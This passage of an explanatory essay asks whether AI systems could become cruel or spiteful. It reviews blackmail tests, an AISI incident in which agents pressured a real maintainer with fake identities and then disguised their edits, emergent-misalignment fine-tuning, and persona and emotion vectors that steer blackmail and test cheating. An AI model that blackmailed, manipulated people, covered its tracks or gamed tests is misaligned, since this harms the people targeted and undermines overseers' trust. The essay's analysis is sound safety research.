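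Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". The 96 per cent rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI assistant in a real office would blackmail someone.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. Showing a model examples of good behavior in very similar scenarios reduced its rate of misaligned behavior across three such tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

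A perfect score on one test is still limited evidence. After training on artificial scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but Anthropic found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. The company also says its audits cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic actions on its own initiative.

Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) re-ran the blackmail scenario and got clear refusals when models reasoned in the standard way, though with only three runs on each reasoning model. *The Shadow Self* (2026) used a different benchmark and found blackmail in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer for each of ten models. GPT-4.1's rate was 0.35 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in Anthropic's study, and the gap probably reflects differences between the scenarios more than progress in making models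 safer. The same benchmark found deception in 17 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Blackmail may be rare mainly because few situations involve a secret worth using.

### The pressured maintainer

The executive in Anthropic's study was fictional. But in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had been trying to manipulate real people.

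The agents were asked to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

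AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. This supports AISI's conclusion, because we would expect a vindictive agent to go after the person who caught it rather than look for a way to continue despite the challenge.

Pressure from invented colleagues is far less severe than torture. But as with a threat, the agent applied psychological pressure to a person because that person's decision stood in the way of its goal.

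AISI's set-up made such behavior easier. The testers had allowed access to the open internet, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. Mistakes in some instructions led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic plans to assess the records itself. For now, the incident resembles the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month, in which agents also harmed outsiders to get through a test, apparently without malice.

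### Whether the motive matters to the victim

During any given hour of pain, victims do not care whether they are being hurt out of cruelty or as a means to something else. Harm used as a means need not be milder than cruelty, since someone making a threat may look for what the victim fears most and choose the same thing a sadist would.

But the motive determines what would end the harm, as it did with the loud music, including whether bargaining could. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that an agent with an intrinsic preference for frustrating others is less likely to settle a conflict peacefully. It minds less when a fight destroys resources on both sides, because the other side's losses please it, and it finds winning more rewarding for the same reason.

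To see how this affects bargaining, suppose the threatener in Clifton's example gets some satisfaction, measured in the same units as the payoffs, from each unit the target loses. The target still loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing.

| Satisfaction per unit the target loses | Threatener's payoff if the target gives in | Threatener's payoff if it carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 |
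| 0.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 13 |

A threatener with no malice loses by carrying out its threat, so it has a reason to accept a smaller payment instead. With malice at 0.5, it still prefers compliance but also gains from carrying out the threat if the target refuses, so it would make the threat however unlikely the target was to give in. With malice at 1.5, it would rather carry out the threat than have its demand met, so the target has no reason to give in, because the threatener will want to hurt the target even if it complies.

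The motive also determines what would prevent the harm. Legal penalties or the prospect of retaliation raise *c*. If *c* rose from 2 to 10 in the original example, the threat would be worth making only if *p* exceeded 1/2. A known policy of refusal lowers *p*. Neither measure would work as well against an agent that wanted its victims to suffer. The penalties would have to outweigh its satisfaction as well as its gains, and a refusal would give it a chance to inflict harm it already wanted to inflict.

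Clifton discusses another defence, surrogate goals, which Baumann proposed. Suppose an AI system runs a hospital, and criminals might threaten its patients to extort money. The system adopts the goal of protecting a meaningless file, and responds to threats against the file as it would to threats against the patients. If the file is slightly easier to threaten, a criminal who only wants money will threaten the file. If negotiations fail, he deletes the file and nobody is hurt. The defence wouldn't stop a criminal who wanted the patients to suffer, because he would ignore the file.

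Surrogate goals are still only a proposal. The threatener has to believe that the system will act as though the file mattered. Clifton also worries that a system might adopt further surrogates to protect the first, giving up more resources each time. The defence assumes that the threatener stays free of malice, but Macé and colleagues warn that training which favors harsh punishment could produce agents that want punishment for its own sake.

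## What models trained on human text inherit

Yudkowsky thought a machine would not be resentful unless its programmers built the complicated machinery that resentment needs. The opposing view is that developers now build something like that machinery by accident whenever they train a model on human writing. This inheritance argument has four premises:

1. A model cannot predict human writing well unless it models the motives of the people in it, including cruel and vengeful people.
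2. Post-training does not create a character from nothing. It selects one from the many that the model has learned to imitate, and adjusts it.
3. The other patterns remain in the model, where an unusual prompt, situation or round of training can activate them.
4. An active pattern affects what a system does as well as what it writes.

If all four hold, a system could act cruelly or punish people even though nobody intended it to.

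It is hard to deny that predicting human text requires a model to track what people want and know. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model (one fresh from pre-training) completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model can't write that without keeping track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

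Human writing also contains a lot of patience and kindness, and a model learns those too. The argument therefore shows at most that a model could be cruel in the ways humans are, not that it is likely to be. How likely that is depends mostly on the last two premises.

### What lies beneath the character

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and declared its love for them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain this behavior as role play, though many people took it as a glimpse of the chatbot's real nature. Before a conversation begins, the software gives the model a hidden passage describing a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. The conversation is added to the same text, so a user can lead the model to play a different character, sometimes without meaning to. Fiction contains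 many rejected lovers and many AI systems that attack humans to protect themselves, and a model can start playing either role.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who thinks of an object for others to guess will normally stick with it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not fixed on one beforehand. In the same way, a chatbot's threat may come from a range of characters who fit the conversation so far, rather than from one settled character with a grudge.

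Shanahan and colleagues call these characters simulacra. The simulator is the model that produces them, together with the software that samples its text. The simulator has no goals, not even simulated ones, though a simulacrum can appear to have them. A user who tricks a model into abuse has therefore learned that its training text contained abuse, not that the model has a hidden agenda. But if the system can send email or use a bank account, a threat made in character does as much damage as any other.

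Their account is about base models, and they say that further training may make the distinction between simulator and simulacra less clear. The persona selection account of Marks and colleagues covers models that have had this further training. It treats the Assistant as a character whose goals can be discussed just as David's can.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything beneath the Assistant also has goals. The "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, is at one extreme. It holds that the network has inscrutable goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. The "operating system" view, at the other extreme, holds that the network runs the Assistant much as the laws of physics run a person, and has no goals of its own. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to keep users engaged, even though none of the characters cares about engagement.

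One reported experiment makes the extreme views harder to hold. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. Although Claude was completing the user's message rather than writing its own reply, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice. That could mean the network itself has preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

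The disagreement has limited bearing on the question of cruelty. A goal that a network learned from scratch, independently of any character, would have no particular reason to resemble human hatred and would be more likely to lead to incidental or instrumental harm. Human-like cruelty would have to come from a human-like character. Marks and colleagues expect that, if their account is right, dangerous behavior will come from familiar traits such as paranoia, megalomania and resentment. For example, a model might portray the Assistant as believing that people have mistreated it and resenting them for it, which could lead it to sabotage its developer out of revenge. This is a prediction, and in their experience Claude Opus 4.6 does not express resentment towards Anthropic, although it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

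### From insecure code to hostile answers

The best-known evidence that training can activate a dormant character is the "emergent misalignment" that Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

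*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

Marks and colleagues explain this by treating each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In the simplest version, the odds that the character is malicious rather than helpful after *n* examples are

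odds after = odds before × *r*ⁿ,

where *r* is how many times likelier a malicious programmer is to give that answer. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and *r* is 10 (both figures are invented). After three examples the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1. But if the user asked for insecure code, say for a class, a helpful programmer would write it too. Then *r* is 1 and the odds never move.

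Real models do not update this neatly. After 6,000 examples the formula would leave no doubt about malice, yet the fine-tuned models still answer many questions normally. Malice is also only one possible explanation, because a careless or sarcastic programmer might write the same code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on bad advice made it broadly misaligned in every domain they tried, while training it on good advice did not. When a user asked for ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of safety training cannot fully explain it.

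It also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards are enough because the model already contains a representation of a bad character, which the reward only has to activate. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

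They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to match a recognizable theme. At each stage of its calculation, the model produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A feature is a direction *v* in the space of such lists. Researchers can "steer" the model by replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, which strengthens the feature if *α* is positive and weakens it if *α* is negative.

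From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, and then the ten that best controlled misalignment. They named the strongest "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose parameters are public. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found stories of villains and domination.

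This is good evidence that harmful characters survive post-training and that a narrow intervention can bring them out, but it is weaker evidence of cruelty. Six of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm or something close to it, and steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character. Their definition of misalignment includes promoting anything illegal or unethical, so it covers advice to rob a bank, which someone could give without hating anybody. Only about 7 per cent of their test questions ask for opinions about humans.

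The misaligned character was also easy to remove. After 35 training steps on secure code, the misaligned version of GPT-4o gave bad answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. Some other bad behaviors did not fully return to normal. A model trained to cheat on real programming tasks, which is closer to what might happen by accident, became more deceptive but showed no broad misalignment.

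### A direction for evil

Chen and colleagues, also in 2025, looked for character traits directly instead of starting from bad training. They compared a model's internal activity when it showed a trait with its activity when it didn't, and called the difference a "persona vector". Marks and colleagues report that these vectors cause the matching behavior, and that training data, instructions and examples in the prompt can strengthen or weaken them. The vector for one trait, "evil", breaks down into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

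*Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines its evil persona as seeking to "cause suffering to humans out of malice and hatred" and taking satisfaction in human pain. This definition is very close to sadism, but it also includes hatred and a taste for manipulation, so a vector based on it cannot show which motive a model has. The paper also extracts vectors for a humorous persona and for a "loser" who gives up easily. A model that can write as one of these characters does not necessarily share the character's traits, and the same is true of the evil persona's cruelty. A vector could reveal a motive only if it became active without anyone asking for the character and then changed what the system chose to do.

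### Desperation and anger

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, came closer to testing this. To get a vector for each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional text.

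The vectors respond to more than emotional words. The "afraid" vector grew more active as the dose of Tylenol a user claimed to have taken became more dangerous, although only the number in the message changed.

They also affect the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Activating the "hostile" vector while Claude read about an activity lowered its score by 303 points on average. By the usual formula, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against some alternative would then win only about 15 per cent of the time. Claude was therefore less inclined to choose an activity when the hostile vector was active, the opposite of what one would expect if it enjoyed hostility.

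Anthropic's shorter account, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes steering an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test. Before steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. Both vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. With "desperate" strengthened, the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed while the cheating increased, so a reader of the transcript would not have noticed anything wrong.

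A moderate amount of anger made blackmail more common, but a large amount led the model to send the secret to the whole company. Anthropic points out that this destroyed the model's leverage. Unlike blackmail driven by desperation, the harm no longer served the goal of staying in operation.

This looks a lot like revenge, but strong steering can also disrupt a model's reasoning, and the model may have exposed the affair because it failed to plan ahead. Researchers could test this by steering equally hard in directions unrelated to anger and checking whether the model still exposed the affair. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* includes a control of this kind for calm and desperation. In that test of a single model, the blackmail rate fell from 67 to 13 per cent with steering towards calm and rose to 80 per cent with steering towards desperation. At twice the strength,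 steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left most of the model's output coherent, whereas equally strong steering in random directions made it incoherent. The author puts the chance that the steering effect is real at about 80 per cent.

Critics question how much these vectors have to do with emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that some of the evidence could come from ordinary associations between words, since a story about a desperate man contains words that often appear near "desperate" even if that word is absent. Simple word statistics identified 27 emotions in a separate set of texts with an average score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper acknowledges that this kind of test can't address the steering results or the Tylenol example. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions reorganize how living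 things think, by narrowing attention or speeding up decisions, and that Claude's representations do not. Even if both criticisms are right, the vectors still matter here if adding one makes a model more likely to blackmail someone, because it then influences the model's choices.

### Stories about hostile AI

The characters that a model learns to imitate include fictional AI systems, many of which are villains. Anthropic has linked its models' blackmail to such stories. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how models behave by training language models from scratch with different amounts of it.

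The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more got the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in difficult situations. The researchers then asked each model to take the role of an AI assistant and choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make the new system loyal to the old one.

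The artificial documents covered situations from only one of the two sets of questions. The figures are the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary, with most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

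Removing discussion of AI made the models better behaved, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm. Adding more bad examples raised the rate of bad answers only from 45 to 51 per cent on the questions the documents covered, and not at all on the others. Each question has two answers, so a model that picked at random would score 50 per cent, and the increase may reflect confusion as much as hostility.

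After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a bad pattern more easily when the model has already learned it clearly. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign. That was not true in the main experiment, though Tice and colleagues found that adding the text in other ways did have a lasting effect. The benefit of good examples was more durable. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

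The experiment also didn't test cruelty, because the researchers made the bad option useful for many goals, for example by letting the assistant gain resources or avoid shutdown. A model that picks such options has learned that AI characters seek power. The results don't show whether stories about AI systems that hate people produce models that hate people.

### Three objections to the inheritance argument

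One could accept all these results and still say that models are only imitating. The 20 questions example supports this, and so does the finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that emotion vectors are mostly local. If Claude writes a story about a furious man, the "angry" vector tracks his emotion and fades when the story ends. The researchers found no lasting neural activity corresponding to a mood of Claude's own.

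But a character doesn't need a permanent mood to be consistent. A model rereads the conversation as it writes each new word, and Sofroniew and colleagues note that it can use the earlier text to track how a character feels. An agent that has written angry notes to itself could stay angry for as long as those notes remain in its input. The objection does count against the idea that the anger would outlast the task, because if deleting the notes ended the anger, the preference behind it was not very deep.

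Another objection is that assistant training suppresses the bad characters, and the evidence for this is strong. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone, and post-training reduced the activity of high-intensity emotions such as exasperation. Wang and colleagues needed only a little good data to undo the damage from training on insecure code.

The reply is that training can suppress a pattern without deleting it. Marks and colleagues cite research in which models kept most of their internal features through post-training, and in one study fewer than 1 per cent of the features were new afterwards. They also describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found that emotional conversations could pull a model away from its Assistant character. Anthropic worries that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to hide the underlying pattern instead. All this makes suppression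 look less reliable, but a suppressed pattern still needs something to activate it. The objection seems to me to hold for ordinary use, but not for unusual training or hostile users.

Developers increasingly train models on long tasks with checkable results. The last objection is that enough of this training might replace human-like motives with something else. Goal-directed behavior does not have to come from imitating people, since networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues agree that their account could become less accurate as post-training grows.

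They also explain why it might not. Training tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers, and a model that can already imitate people with goals can use that ability to pursue goals of its own. Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, and they did not notice their account becoming less useful over the year. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 are consistent with both possibilities. They were preoccupied with a scorer, as one might expect after long training on scores, but they also helped one another in ways that looked rather human.

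If this last objection is right, both the danger of human-like cruelty and any kindness the models had inherited would fade. The result could be the indifferent agent that Bostrom and Omohundro described.

### Telling a held motive from a performed one

A system holds a motive, rather than performing it, if the motive is a lasting preference that guides what the system does. Four criteria help distinguish held motives from performed ones, and a system can meet some without meeting others.

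A motive that a system really holds persists across contexts. A vengeful system should go after a wrongdoer in both email and programming tasks, whether or not the prompt reads like a thriller. Researchers can test for this by rewording the scenario, changing the character's name or removing earlier angry messages. If the hostility disappears when the wording changes, the system was probably continuing a story rather than acting on a motive of its own.

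The agent also gives something up to cause the harm. A chatbot loses nothing by writing "I will make you suffer." It is stronger evidence of cruelty if a system knowingly sacrifices points, money or progress on its task to hurt someone. One way to measure this is with games in which players can give up points or money to punish one another.

Researchers can test for a real wish to harm by checking whether it persists when the harm brings no benefit, as in the noisy neighbor example. They also need to rule out an earlier commitment to carry out a threat, which can look the same.

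Finally, an internal representation of a motive, such as hatred, should drive the behavior. It should become active without steering before the system causes harm, and weakening it should reduce the harm while leaving the system's other abilities intact. This guards against mistaking an error for malice. Finding a vector for hatred is not enough, because a model also needs one to understand hatred in a novel.

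The models trained on insecure code do well on two of the four criteria. Their misalignment extends to many subjects, and weakening one internal feature reduces it. But they mostly answered questions, so nobody knows whether they would give anything up to hurt a person or continue once it was pointless. Under strong anger, Claude gave up its leverage by exposing the executive, which looks like a sacrifice with no benefit, and an internal representation caused it. But the researchers had induced the anger, and there is no evidence that it would have lasted after they stopped.

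## Sadism and spite

Psychologists usually define sadism in terms of pleasure. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, use "cruelty" for the behavior and "sadism" for the disposition to enjoy it. A broader sense of sadism requires only an intrinsic preference for others' suffering. This sense is easier to apply to machines because researchers can observe what an AI system chooses but not whether it enjoys anything.

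The preference may depend on a condition, such as the belief that the victim deserves to suffer. The definition excludes acts that only look sadistic. A spectator at a bullfight may admire the matador and not care about the bull. He would enjoy the show just as much if he learned that the bull felt no pain, whereas a sadist would be disappointed.

Psychopathy also differs from sadism. Buckels and colleagues describe psychopaths as having no qualms about hurting others but mostly doing so to get something. A psychopath might stab a man for his wallet but would have no reason to do it if the man had nothing to take. The indifferent AI system that Bostrom and Omohundro described resembles a psychopath more than a sadist.

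Macé and colleagues define spite as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want. A sadist wants the victim to suffer, while a spiteful agent wants to keep the victim from getting what she wants. The same act usually satisfies both motives, but a spiteful man might secretly burn the letters that his rival hoped historians would read. If the rival dies without finding out, the spiteful man has frustrated his wishes without making him suffer.

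A torturer who enjoys inflicting pain is a sadist on either definition. His response to a victim who welcomes the pain, because she believes it will purify her soul, would show whether he is also spiteful. He would carry on if he wanted her to suffer, but would stop if he only wanted to thwart her, because the torture would be giving her what she wants.

A judge might hate passing sentence but think a murderer ought to suffer, even if the punishment deters nobody. Psychologists would not call him a sadist, but he fits the broad definition. Macé and colleagues also count his motive as spite, because their examples include valuing harm to people who have violated a norm. He fits their definition of spite less well, though, because he would still want the murderer to suffer if the murderer asked for punishment as a penance.

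A rival who wants only to see you lose a chess tournament, no matter who beats you, is spiteful. He is not a sadist if he would be just as satisfied to see you take the loss cheerfully. An ordinary competitor wants you to lose only because he wants the trophy and there is only one.

Training could produce spite more easily than sadism. A sadistic agent needs some way to represent suffering, but a spiteful one only needs to represent what others are trying to achieve, which it can learn from a rival's score in many training games.

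### How common sadism is

There seems to be no reliable figure for how many perpetrators of atrocities are sadists. In *Evil*, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister drew on experiments and the accounts of murderers, rapists and torturers, and concluded that most violence has sources other than sadism. *Unmasking Malevolence*, Henderson's review of the book, lists Baumeister's four causes: gain, idealism, wounded pride and sadism. Baumeister thinks sadistic pleasure is real but unusual, and "responsible for only a minority of evil". Most interrogators who use torture, for example, just want information.

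Testimony about sadism is hard to interpret. Victims tend to describe people who enjoyed hurting them, while perpetrators tend to blame circumstances. In an experiment that Henderson describes, participants read a story and retold it from memory as either the victim or the perpetrator. Both groups distorted the facts to the same degree. Even laughter is poor evidence of enjoyment, because people who are hurting someone often laugh out of distress.

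Baumeister suggests that people who enjoy cruelty learn to enjoy it gradually. Someone who causes severe pain for the first time often feels ill. The body counteracts the stress with soothing chemicals, and the relief is pleasant. After many repetitions, the person may start to seek out that relief, much as skydivers do.

Laboratory studies have found milder forms of sadism in ordinary people. Buckels and colleagues asked 71 students to choose between killing bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning toilets and enduring ice water. The bugs had names (Muffin, Ike and Tootsie), and the killing machine was a modified coffee grinder with a hidden barrier that kept them safe. About 27 per cent of the students chose to kill the bugs. The odds of that choice roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in sadism score, after the researchers controlled for traits such as psychopathy.

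In a second study, students could blast an opponent with noise, although the opponent never blasted them. When blasting took no extra work, both psychopathy and sadism predicted more aggression. Other students had to count letters in a page of nonsense text before each blast, and only sadism predicted who would do this. We would expect this of people who want to cause harm for its own sake, since the counting gained them only the chance to blast. But that group had only 39 students, and a result this strong would appear about 8 per cent of the time even if sadism made no difference.

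A later study of 120 people in the Netherlands used similar tasks. According to PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind*, 11 per cent reported more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20 per cent after blasting someone with noise. Psychopathy, particularly the trait of coldheartedness, was the strongest predictor of pleasure, so not caring about suffering and enjoying it may be less distinct than the definitions suggest. Coldhearted participants enjoyed grinding bugs more, but they did not grind more of them.

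Economists use "money burning" games to measure how much people will pay to harm others. In the version used by *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), each token a participant gave up destroyed five of another person's, so 20 tokens, half of what the participant had, could wipe out a bonus of 100. Participants gained nothing by doing this. But the targets had used a language model to look up their answers, and the researchers designed the game so that the main motive for burning would be to punish undeserved earnings. A participant who pays to harm someone may therefore be a sadist, a spiteful rival or someone who thinks the target deserves punishment. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to vary whether the target deserved the money and whether the target would learn of the loss. They could run the same game with AI agents.

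### Where human sadism comes from

Nell (2006), in *Cruelty's rewards*, traces the enjoyment of cruelty to predation. Killing large prey is hard work, so predators evolved to find the signs of success rewarding in themselves, including the animal's struggles, cries and blood. Human hunters inherited these rewards. Cruelty came later, about 1.5 million years ago on Nell's dating, because it requires an intention to cause pain, and therefore some understanding that other creatures have minds. People then used cruelty for punishment, entertainment and social control, all of which displayed the power of whoever inflicted it.

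Some of the evidence comes from apes. Nell reports that chimpanzees become intensely excited when they hunt monkeys, and seem just as excited when they attack other chimpanzees. Bonobos do not hunt monkeys, and they are more peaceful with one another. This difference fits the theory, but the two species could differ for many other reasons.

*Human cruelty is rooted in the reinforcing effects of intraspecific aggression* (2006), a reply to Nell, argues that animals fought their own kind for dominance long before they hunted, and that the rewards of such fighting are a more likely source of cruelty than hunting. Another reply, *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy* (2006), objects that the thrill of a hunt differs from enjoying someone's suffering. It proposes that people are sometimes cruel to those whose vices tempt them. A man struggling to stay sober might find it dangerous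 to sympathize with a drunk, and contempt may be the easiest way to suppress that sympathy.

Predation has no obvious counterpart in AI training, so an AI system could acquire a pleasure in hunting only from what people have written about it. Baumeister's account of gradual enjoyment depends on a body that recovers from stress, which AI systems lack. Dominance is a more plausible motive for AI systems because developers can train agents to beat one another. An agent that gains whenever a rival loses is in much the same position as an animal fighting for rank.

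Reinforcement learning might also lead an AI system to value hurting others for its own sake, as Nell thinks evolution did with hunters. This could happen if the system often had to hurt others to succeed, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before a reward. The idea is speculative, but Nell's requirement that a cruel agent understand other minds is no longer much of an obstacle, since language models can already keep track of what a character wants and fears.

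### Four ways training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four mechanisms by which machine learning could select for spite:

1. Spite can work as a commitment device. Others may give in to an agent that they expect to fight at any cost, so training may favor agents that really are willing to.
2. It can be a direct proxy for reward, if harming other agents is itself a way to score well.
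3. A system can learn it from people, for instance by imitating someone who retaliates even when there is nothing to gain.
4. It can result from a failure to generalize, in which a system applies what it learned in training to situations where it does not fit. A slight pressure towards spite during training could then grow into something stronger.

The second mechanism requires no human example and no bluffing. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions in a game against one rival.

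| Action | Agent's score | Rival's score | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sabotage | 1 | −4 | 5 |

If developers keep the agents with the highest scores, they will keep the builders, who score 3 while the saboteurs score 1. Selecting for the largest lead over the rival will instead keep the saboteurs, who lead by 5 while the builders lead by 3. A saboteur gives up 2 points to lower its rival's score by 4, and each point the rival loses adds as much to the saboteur's lead as a point it gains itself.

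An agent can prefer sabotage even if it values a rival's losses less than its own gains. If the agent values each point the rival loses at *k* of its own points, building is worth 3 and sabotage is worth 1 + 4*k*, so it prefers sabotage when *k* is more than ½.

The advantage of sabotage also depends on the number of rivals. If developers rank agents by their lead over the average of *n* rivals, and sabotage hits only one rival while the others stay at 0, sabotage gives a lead of 1 + 4/*n*, compared with 3 for building. Sabotage therefore gives a larger lead than building when there is one rival, the same lead when there are two, and a smaller lead when there are three or more. This kind of selection is strongest in two-agent contests and small tournaments, because harming one of many opponents mostly helps the others.

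An agent that chooses sabotage in such a game may be competitive rather than spiteful, having learned to want a large lead. Researchers could test this by telling it that only its own score counts from now on. A competitive agent would switch to building, while a spiteful one might still give up 2 points to make its rival lose 4. Macé and colleagues also draw on theoretical work in which selection favors caring about others' preferences only when agents can observe those preferences. An agent that never sees its rival's score has less chance to become spiteful about it.

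Most language model training does not seem to reward sabotaging rivals. Pre-training scores a model's predictions without comparing them to a rival's. Human raters, however, compare two answers, and a common form of reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a problem against the average of other attempts. These scores are relative, but one answer cannot make another worse.

Training by self-play in games such as Go and poker is different, because one player's gain is the other's loss. But capturing an opponent's stone harms nobody, and a system trained only on Go has no concept of a person. The greater danger would come from training general-purpose agents to compete in realistic settings, where they could delete one another's files or mislead one another's customers. In 2023, Macé and colleagues left open how much developers would do this, and companies publish few details of how they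 train groups of agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, which we would not expect if they had been heavily selected for beating their peers.

### Reversing the sign of a training objective

Sadism could also arise by mistake, if a system trained to reduce suffering ended up with the opposite goal. The best-documented case of a reversed goal is the OpenAI bug of 2019, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes. The researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. They also penalized it for drifting too far from natural language, because a model that only chases a high rating may find strange text that scores well and means nothing. Its objective was roughly

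*r* − *βd*,

where *r* is the predicted rating, *d* measures the distance from natural language and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganizing the code, someone reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for the penalty, so training still kept the model's language natural while pushing it toward the worst possible rating. The figures below are invented and assume *β* = 0.1.

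| Text | *r* | *d* | Intended objective (*r* − *βd*) | Whole objective reversed (−*r* + *βd*) | Only the rating reversed (−*r* − *βd*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant sentence | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Nasty sentence | −1 | 1 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 20 | −3 | 3 | −1 |

The pleasant sentence scores highest under the intended objective, gibberish scores highest when the whole objective is reversed, and the nasty sentence scores highest when only the rating is reversed. The researchers called this last result "maximally bad output".

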